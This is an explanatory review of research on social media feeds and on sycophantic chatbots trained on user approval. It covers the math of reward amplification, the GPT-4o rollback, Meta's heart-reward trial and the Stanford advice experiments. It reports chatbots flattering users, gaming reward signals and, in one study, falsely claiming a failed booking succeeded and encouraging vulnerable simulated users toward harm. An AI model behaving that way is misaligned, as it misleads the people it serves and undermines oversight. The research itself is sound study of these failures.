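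In the best-known of these studies, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and compared them with users who kept theirs. The roughly 1,660 participants had all said they would deactivate for $102 or less. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television and some with friends and family. It raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations and lowered knowledge of the news by 0.19. Several weeks after they were free to return, people in the deactivation group were still using the Facebook app over a fifth less than the others.

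The median person wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for those four weeks, yet people who gave it up were slightly happier. They may have overestimated how much they would miss it, which would fit the model of impulse and considered preference. Or they may value things that a happiness survey doesn't measure, such as knowing what is going on. People who gave up Facebook also used it less afterwards, which favours the first explanation, at least for some of them.

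The political findings are less certain. The 2018 study reported that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation by 0.16 SD, and Gauthier and colleagues cite this as evidence that leaving a platform has political effects that switching off its algorithm does not. However, much of the reduction comes from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand their own party's point of view rather than the other party's. Leaving Facebook almost by definition changes the news people see. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer significant, and neither of the study's two measures of affective polarisation changed significantly.

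The 2020 project with Meta included a larger, six-week deactivation experiment. Iyer reports that it covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The experiment found no significant effect on affective polarisation. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Trump, but according to Gauthier and colleagues that effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. In a later analysis of the same experiment, people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. For Instagram the difference was 0.04 SD.

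These gains in mood are small but fairly consistent across the two studies. Participants knew they had deactivated Facebook, however, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The reordering experiments mostly avoid this problem.

### Habit and self-control

A person can benefit from a platform overall and still use it more than they would like. Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in a study of digital addiction, published in 2022, with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

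One randomly chosen group was paid to use these apps less for three weeks, and cut its use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. The researchers took this as a sign of habit, because use should have returned to normal when the payments stopped if it depended only on what people wanted that day.

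Another group got a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, with no payment for using it. People did set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over about twelve weeks. This suggests that they sometimes used the apps more than they wanted to, since otherwise they would have had no reason to restrict their future use.

The researchers fitted an economic model to these findings, in which people may give in to temptation and may not foresee how habits form. They calculated that people would use the apps 31% less without the self-control problem. That figure is the nearest thing available to a measurement of the unwanted items in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and it is much too large to dismiss as disapproval of how other people spend their time. It also implies that more than two-thirds of use is not a failure of self-control.

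The 31% estimate is less certain than the 56 or 22 minutes because it depends on the model being right about why people set limits. It also combines the effects of ranking, notifications and the convenience of a phone. Trials that change one feature, such as autoplay, are better at separating these effects.

### Young people's mental health

All of these experiments recruited adults, but much of the public argument is about teenagers. Most of the evidence on teenagers comes from surveys that ask how much they use social media and how they feel. These surveys can show that the two are correlated, but not whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

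Researchers disagree even about the size of the connection. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt replied that this average mixed social media with television and games, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain 2% to 4% of the variation. A risk that explains little of the overall variation can still matter a great deal to the heaviest users.

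Causal evidence comes mainly from slightly older people. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004. When Facebook arrived at a college, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 SD compared with students at colleges still waiting for it. This is strong evidence that a social network can harm young adults, but it provides little evidence about the effects of engagement ranking, because Facebook had no news feed until September 2006. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, the improvement from leaving Instagram appeared mainly among women under 25, though only in an exploratory analysis.

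Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments found that using less social media improved well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations on average, which was not distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that the review combined studies lasting a few days with studies lasting weeks. A heavy user who stops for two days may feel worse because of withdrawal, so the short studies could hide a benefit that takes longer to appear. Their concern about duration is reasonable, but they chose how to divide the studies by length after seeing the results.

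Companies hold evidence that outsiders rarely see. Documents leaked from Facebook in 2021 included a slide saying that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues, and that on other matters, such as loneliness, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both the slide and the reply rely on teenagers' own views of what caused their feelings, which are a useful warning about which users to study but can't show how the same girls would have felt without Instagram. Court filings made public in 2025 allege that Meta also had experimental evidence, from a 2020 test in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed.

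The deeper disagreement is about what kind of evidence should count. Haidt points out that depression among teenagers, especially girls, rose in several countries in the early 2010s, just as smartphones and social media took over their social lives. He argues that experiments on individuals miss most of the harm, because a girl who quits alone loses touch with her friends, whereas if her whole class quit, they might see more of each other. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, answers that years of research have found small and mixed associations, and that studies following the same teenagers over time suggest that those who already have problems turn to social media more. She also worries that blaming phones distracts from other causes of distress.

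Haidt is right that an experiment on one person at a time can't measure an effect on a whole group, but evidence that the group effect is large is still missing. Experiments that assign whole schools or groups of friends to different conditions would do much more to settle the question than another survey. A harm that is small on average could also include serious harm to a minority, and studies that report only averages can't show how large that minority is.

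### Feeds that write their own content

None of these experiments tested a feed whose content a model generates for each user. Even the rankings that added posts to people's feeds used only existing posts. The company tests of generated content described earlier did not track users' mood, knowledge or attitudes over time.

The small effects above are not necessarily an upper limit, because the supply of posts constrained several of the experiments. Piccardi and colleagues could add only about 11 hostile posts per person per day, and had to take them from other participants' feeds. A generator would not have this limit. However, generated posts could also have weaker effects than real ones. A furious post from a real politician or neighbour reveals something about what that person thinks, and readers may care less about a post they know a machine made up.

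The lasting effect of X's algorithm seems to depend on people choosing to follow activists, so it may not carry over to a feed without authors, where there is nobody to follow. Any lasting influence from such a feed would have to come through the system's record of the user or a change in the user's views. The feed would also have no chronological list of posts from accounts the user chose, which Milli and colleagues and others used as a comparison.

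A direct test would need to randomly assign people to see either generated or existing items, on the same topics and chosen for the same objective, so that any difference in outcomes came from the generation. It would also have to run for months and measure people's well-being as well as the time they spent on the feed. A browser extension could do part of this by replacing posts in an ordinary feed with generated ones. Researchers would probably need the company's cooperation to test a system that learns from each user and rewrites its content accordingly.

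## How does training on user approval produce sycophantic chatbots?

A chatbot already writes something new for each user, and its developers train it on people's reactions to its answers. Even if those people only slightly prefer flattering answers to honest ones, the trained chatbot may flatter most of the time, because training can exaggerate a preference.

### From a 60% preference to 86% flattery

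Suppose a chatbot can give only two answers to the café owner whose budget leaves out rent. It can flatter the owner by calling the numbers solid, or honestly point out that the rent is missing. Suppose also that raters compare the two answers many times and choose the flattering one 60% of the time.

The reward model has to turn these choices into scores. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards *r*:

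$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. To win 60% of the time, the flattering answer needs a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

Developers then adjust the chatbot to earn higher rewards. With no other constraint it would end up always giving the higher-scoring answer, and a real chatbot would also drift towards strange text that exploits flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *π*₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities and *π* for the trained model's, training maximises

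$$E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and the coefficient *β* sets how much that distance costs. The best possible solution is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

When there are two possible answers, this multiplies the odds of flattery by *e* to the power of the reward advantage divided by *β*. Suppose the starting model flatters in 10% of cases, which is odds of 1 to 9, and *β* is 0.1. The multiplier is *e* to the power of 4.05, or about 57.7, so the new odds are 57.7 to 9, which means the trained model flatters in about 86% of cases.

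The table repeats the calculation for other preferences and for a much heavier penalty.

| Raters choosing flattery | Reward advantage | Final flattery, *β* = 1 | Final flattery, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 12% | 45% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 14% | 86% |

The exaggeration works in both directions. If 60% of raters prefer the honest answer, the same training almost eliminates flattery.

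The example assumes that the reward model was trained on enough comparisons to learn the 60% exactly, that the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and that training reaches the best solution. Real training only approximates these conditions. The result also depends on how often the model flatters at the start, because training can't amplify flattery if the model never produces any.

A real chatbot can also word its answer in countless ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light training increases agreement with a user's false belief if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Raters can choose agreement more often even when its average reward is lower. Suppose one flattering answer competes with five equally likely honest ones. It beats four of them 70% of the time, but loses 99% of the time to the fifth,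 which gives the café owner a corrected budget. The flattering answer wins 56% of all comparisons, but the formula gives a lopsided defeat a lot of weight. The flattering answer's reward is therefore 0.24 below the honest average, and light training would make this chatbot more honest.

The more heavily a chatbot is trained on user approval, the more its behaviour depends on the few answers with the highest rewards. If some rare flattering answers score extremely well, training can make flattery more common even when honest answers score higher on average.

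### What raters and reward models prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that people's judgements favour flattery. The researchers first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised an argument more if the user said they liked it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

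To find out why, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the human judgements that Anthropic used in training. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature helped an answer win. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of winning, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. That effect is small, but in the two-answer example a 56% preference would still raise flattery from 10% to about 55%.

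Sharma and colleagues also wrote replies to users who believed one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favoured the sycophantic reply, which was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts, while the correction had no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but the sycophantic reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

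Human raters also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. The raters did not hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so the test measured whether outsiders can recognise a persuasive falsehood, not how people react to being told they are wrong.

During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to give biased feedback on users' texts and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat such mistakes or to agree with wrong answers that users suggested. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

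Shapira and colleagues' experiments may explain such mixed results. The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On the rest, they scored the correcting replies higher, so whether training makes a chatbot more sycophantic overall depends partly on the questions people ask it.

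The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted behaviour. For each prompt, they drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-*N*. This method can amplify flattery without changing the model. In the two-answer example, a model that flatters 10% of the time has a 34% chance of producing at least one flattering answer in four attempts and an 81% chance in sixteen, and the reward model picks a flattering answer whenever one appears. In the experiment, sycophancy rose with *N* on the prompts where agreement earned higher rewards and fell on the others.

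Training on raters' approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at each available stage of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training backed down to some degree. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained models gave up answers they had held firmly as often as ones they had held loosely. Further training usually begins with imitating example conversations, before any raters compare answers, so polite apologies in those examples could also teach a model to back down. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, so a remedy for one kind may not work on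 the other.

The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested are now several generations old. Anthropic has since studied how people ask Claude for personal guidance, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted the study in May 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that sycophancy gets worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because a rater who holds a misconception will tend to favour answers that agree with it. Ratings from ordinary users nearly always come from the person who asked, and in 2025 OpenAI gave those ratings a new role in training ChatGPT.

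### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The updated model flattered people. In Willison's favourite example, it called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "absolutely brilliant". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

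The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary reward is 0.2 higher for the honest reply to the café owner, while the reward from users' ratings is 0.6 higher for the flattering one. The honest reply leads by 0.12 if ratings make up 10% of the total reward, but the flattering reply leads by 0.12 if they make up 40%. With the same penalty of 0.1 and starting rate of 10%, training on the first mixture reduces flattery to 3%, while training on the second raises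 it to 27%. OpenAI has not disclosed the real weights.

Several checks failed to stop the update:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used in deciding whether to launch tracked sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on harm by malicious users.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on the list of things they were testing for.

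OpenAI had to choose between heeding the testers' unease and trusting the good test results, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just been trained to score well on.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and user feedback. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Willison at first suspected that the cause was the old system prompt's instruction to match the user's "vibe", but he later noted that OpenAI had confirmed it was not.

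OpenAI's explanation is still uncertain. The company called it an early assessment, and its account doesn't include a test of the same update without the new reward, which would have shown how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

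### Training on hearts

Meta has published a more controlled test of the same idea, which varied only the weight given to users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI assistant would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week.

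The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how heavily they weighted the predicted chance of a user giving a response a heart. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. In a live A/B test, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more.

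Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in the paper's results, although its introduction describes the training as "maintaining helpfulness and safety". Helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. With too much weight on hearts, the assistant also began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts when ending a conversation, so saying goodbye was probably an easy way to get them.

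The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart when a chatbot declines their request. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### Learning whom to flatter

Users differ in what they approve of, and a chatbot can learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

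In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved if the chatbot encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

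The researchers then made the users in the first setting more realistic. They gave 98% of them a background that suggested independence, and these users approved of sound advice. The other 2% had traits suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged them to do harmful things. The trained model gave the independent users appropriate answers but encouraged the susceptible ones to do harmful things.

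The two-answer calculation helps explain why such a small group matters. Suppose 2% of users choose the flattering answer 90% of the time and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If the model can't tell them apart, users choose flattery in only about 31% of comparisons, and training almost eliminates it. But a chatbot's answer depends on the whole conversation, including anything the conversation reveals about the user. If the model can recognise the 2%, the formula applies to them separately, and the model ends up flattering them almost every time, regardless of what the other 98% prefer.

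Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change after this training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. OpenAI's A/B test also relied on aggregate measures, and an average over all users could hide the same pattern.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead talked more users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

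These experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how common such users are, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of. The manipulation didn't require a system that plans far ahead, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In early trials with up to ten exchanges, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, apparently because the training became unstable.

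### Approval and time spent

User approval and time spent are different training targets, and they can conflict. A user may react with a heart when a chatbot says "Bye! Sending Love!", but that reply also encourages the user to leave. A reward for longer conversations would discourage it and might favour a reply that ends with a question. The favoured reply need not be flattering, since an argument can also prolong a conversation.

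Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters, openly optimised for continued use. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used past conversations to train a reward model that predicts whether a user will keep chatting after a reply. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the highest-scoring one. Like any best-of-*N* method, this did not change the chatbot itself.

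The team also tried a reward model that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another version, and one that predicted both reactions. They randomly assigned new users to one of these systems or to the same chatbot without a reward model, and followed them for thirty days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
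|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 percentage points. The reward for continuing the conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Optimising for accepted replies, a signal closer to approval, brought more people back and barely lengthened conversations. A company that wants long-term users may therefore have a commercial reason to train for approval, which risks sycophancy.

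The experiment doesn't show that people were better off, because it measured only how they used the app and rated replies. The paper also reads like a draft, with some numbers still marked "X". According to its summary, conversations grew by up to 70%, but the largest increase in its results is about 54%, part of which came from switching to a different chatbot.

Meta trains its social chatbots using both approval and engagement. *CharacterFlywheel*, by Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators rank replies by how engaging they are, and a reward model trained on these rankings provides the main reward. Meta also predicts whether a user will reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It found these signals too noisy to be the main reward, so it used them only to help choose training examples.

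Meta judged each new model in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight models it tested after the public launch improved engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. Keeping the models that do best in such tests would push the chatbot towards engagement over many generations, even if the reward contained no usage data.

Some measures of use are particularly risky as rewards in sensitive settings. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tested rewards for a therapy-style chatbot, mostly in simulation. Rewarding the chatbot only for drawing longer messages from users led them to dwell on their problems and show more signs of distress. Training directly for predicted retention achieved little, and a mixture of many signals worked better.

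The table shows how the companies in these accounts have used the two kinds of signal.

| Company and product | Approval | Continued use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, as a training reward and in A/B tests | Usage patterns, in A/B tests |
| Meta, Meta AI assistant | Users' hearts, as a training reward in an experiment | Retention, in choosing hearts as the signal |
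| Meta, social characters | Users' thumbs-up, in choosing training examples | Annotators' rankings of how engaging replies are, as the main reward; predicted replies, in choosing training examples; engagement, in A/B tests |
| Chai Research | Whether users accept a reply, in choosing what to show | Whether users continue, in choosing what to show |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Raters' judgements of helpfulness, as a training reward | None described |

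None of these companies reports using minutes spent as a training reward. Chai's prediction of whether the user will continue comes closest, but Chai used it to select replies, not to train the chatbot. Published accounts support the claim that OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval, but not that it trained the model to keep people chatting.

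## How do flattering and attention-seeking chatbots affect people?

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel of their own may act on the reply. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford University measured how often chatbots endorse what these users have done and how that endorsement affects them.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

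The team gave 11 models three sets of texts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or newspaper columnists had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all 2,000 posts. The third contained 6,560 sentences in which people described doing or planning something questionable, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

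For the first and third sets, GPT-4o labelled each reply according to whether it endorsed the user's action, objected to it or did neither. The researchers then calculated

$$\text{endorsement rate}=\frac{\text{replies that endorse}}{\text{replies that endorse}+\text{replies that object}}$$

The best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a gap in percentage points, though some accounts treat it as a relative difference. On the requests for advice, the human endorsement rate was 39%. In the earlier preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the rates for the 11 models average about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. A relative difference of 49% would have put the models at 58%.

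The figure of 49 is probably the average of the three sets' results, which were 48, 51 and 47. Only the first result is a measured gap between models and people. In the second set, the human rate is zero because the researchers picked posts where readers had blamed the writer. The third result, 47%, is just how often the models endorsed the action.

The endorsement rate also leaves out the replies that took no clear side, which were most of them. The table uses the preprint's counts to show all the replies to requests for advice.

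| | Endorses | Objects | Neither | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

Mistral-7B endorsed users' actions slightly less often than people did, yet its endorsement rate is nearly twice as high as theirs because it hardly ever objected. None of the 11 models objected in more than about 7% of its replies. So the models differed most consistently from the human advisers in how rarely they told anyone they were making a mistake. Most of the advisers' answers were popular Reddit comments, so they may have been blunter than a friend would be.

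On the Reddit disputes, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. They had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would also have cleared about half. This result is therefore better evidence of poor judgement than of flattery. When the models could answer freely, the endorsement rate was 56%. On the questionable actions, the average was 47%, but individual models ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.

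### Effects on a quarrel

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being a Reddit user who had been in the wrong in a dispute. In one dispute, a man had told his family about his wife's pregnancy three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either defended or criticised them, then wrote a message to the other person.

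In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as one over leaving somebody out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two chatbots, both GPT-4o with different instructions. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both were instructed to stay polite and empathetic.

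The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were with the flattering replies than with the critical ones. The scales run to seven points.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
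| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In the live chats, people who talked to the flattering version were 25% surer that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. People also wrote messages to the other person, which are closer to actual behaviour than ratings are. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of these messages contained an apology or an admission of fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

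These effects are large compared with those of social media feeds. The width of the intervals implies that the live chats shifted people's belief that they were right by roughly 0.6 SD and their willingness to repair by about 0.25 SD. Most of the feed experiments found effects of around 0.1 SD or less. But participants answered immediately after the conversation, and the researchers made the two chatbots as different as they could.

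The study's main weakness is that it compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral chatbot in between. If the flattered group ends up a point surer of itself than the criticised group, flattery may have raised the first group's confidence, criticism may have lowered the second's, or both. In the live chats, it is also unclear which chatbot distorted people's judgement. The researchers deliberately asked about situations in which either side could have a case, so the critical chatbot may have told some participants they were at fault when they had done nothing wrong.

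Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. They also gave the same conversations to ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed users' actions about as often as the flattering chatbot did. The flattering chatbot therefore resembles the commercial chatbots people were using in 2025, but no company would be likely to sell one instructed to disapprove, like the other chatbot in the experiment.

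The flattering chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the critical one did so much more often. It's plausible that hearing about that perspective, more than the chatbot's verdict, made people more willing to apologise, but the experiment didn't vary the two separately. A more useful comparison would be with a chatbot that asked how the other person might have felt.

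The results on trust and reuse have the same limit. People preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that condemned them, but they might prefer a tactful, honest chatbot to a flatterer, just as Sharma and colleagues' raters usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation. Participants also only said they intended to return, and nobody checked whether they did.

The first two experiments also tested two remedies. Making the reply sound less warm and human had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that the reply came from an AI instead of a person made them rate it lower and trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much. Labelling replies as AI-written is therefore unlikely to solve this problem. Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, and similar numbers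 of people described the flattering and critical chatbots as objective.

### Sycophancy in ordinary use

The Stanford team tested models that were on the market in the spring and summer of 2025, and several generations have followed. The most recent figures on everyday use come from the study that Willison quoted, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier found that roughly 6% of these, or about 38,000, were from people asking what they should do in their own lives.

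A second classifier, also running on a Claude model, checked those conversations for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates cover only conversations in which people asked for guidance.

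Claude was sycophantic in 25% of the conversations about relationships. These made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of all the sycophancy the classifier found. Claude often agreed that the other person was at fault after hearing only the user's account, or helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. It was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others, and users pushed back most about relationships.

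Anthropic's 9% and the Stanford study's 79% for an older Claude measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the problem has nearly gone. Anthropic counted sycophantic conversations as a share of all guidance conversations, while the Stanford study counted endorsements as a share of the replies that took a side. Endorsements made up 18% of all the older Claude's replies, and an endorsement can be justified rather than sycophantic.

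Anthropic used its findings to train newer models on invented relationship problems, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in this area. The test had models continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had already flattered the user, which is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have just said. But almost any different model might do somewhat better on conversations that earlier models had failed. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training, because much else changed between the two models. A Claude model graded the results, and staff checked a small sample by hand.

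Transcripts can't show what people did after a conversation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied this in a trial with about 2,300 British adults. Three-quarters of those who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted with it about hobbies. Because people seem to act on what chatbots tell them, flattery is more worrying than it would be if they only enjoyed it.

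### Four weeks with a chatbot

Researchers have to follow people over time to see whether they become lonelier or more attached. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and together exchanged over 300,000 messages with it. The study was a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI.

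The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the end they compared loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. But the participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. Headlines about lonely chatbot users are based on this second result, which is only a correlation, like the survey findings on teenagers and social media. To find out whether heavy use makes people lonelier, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did with social media.

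The lack of significant effects also doesn't show that design is harmless. Each of the three modes had about 327 people, so the margin of error for comparing any two was about 0.15 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for how people felt at the start. The trial could easily have missed an effect the size of the well-being gain from leaving Facebook, which was 0.09 SD. And because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, it can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

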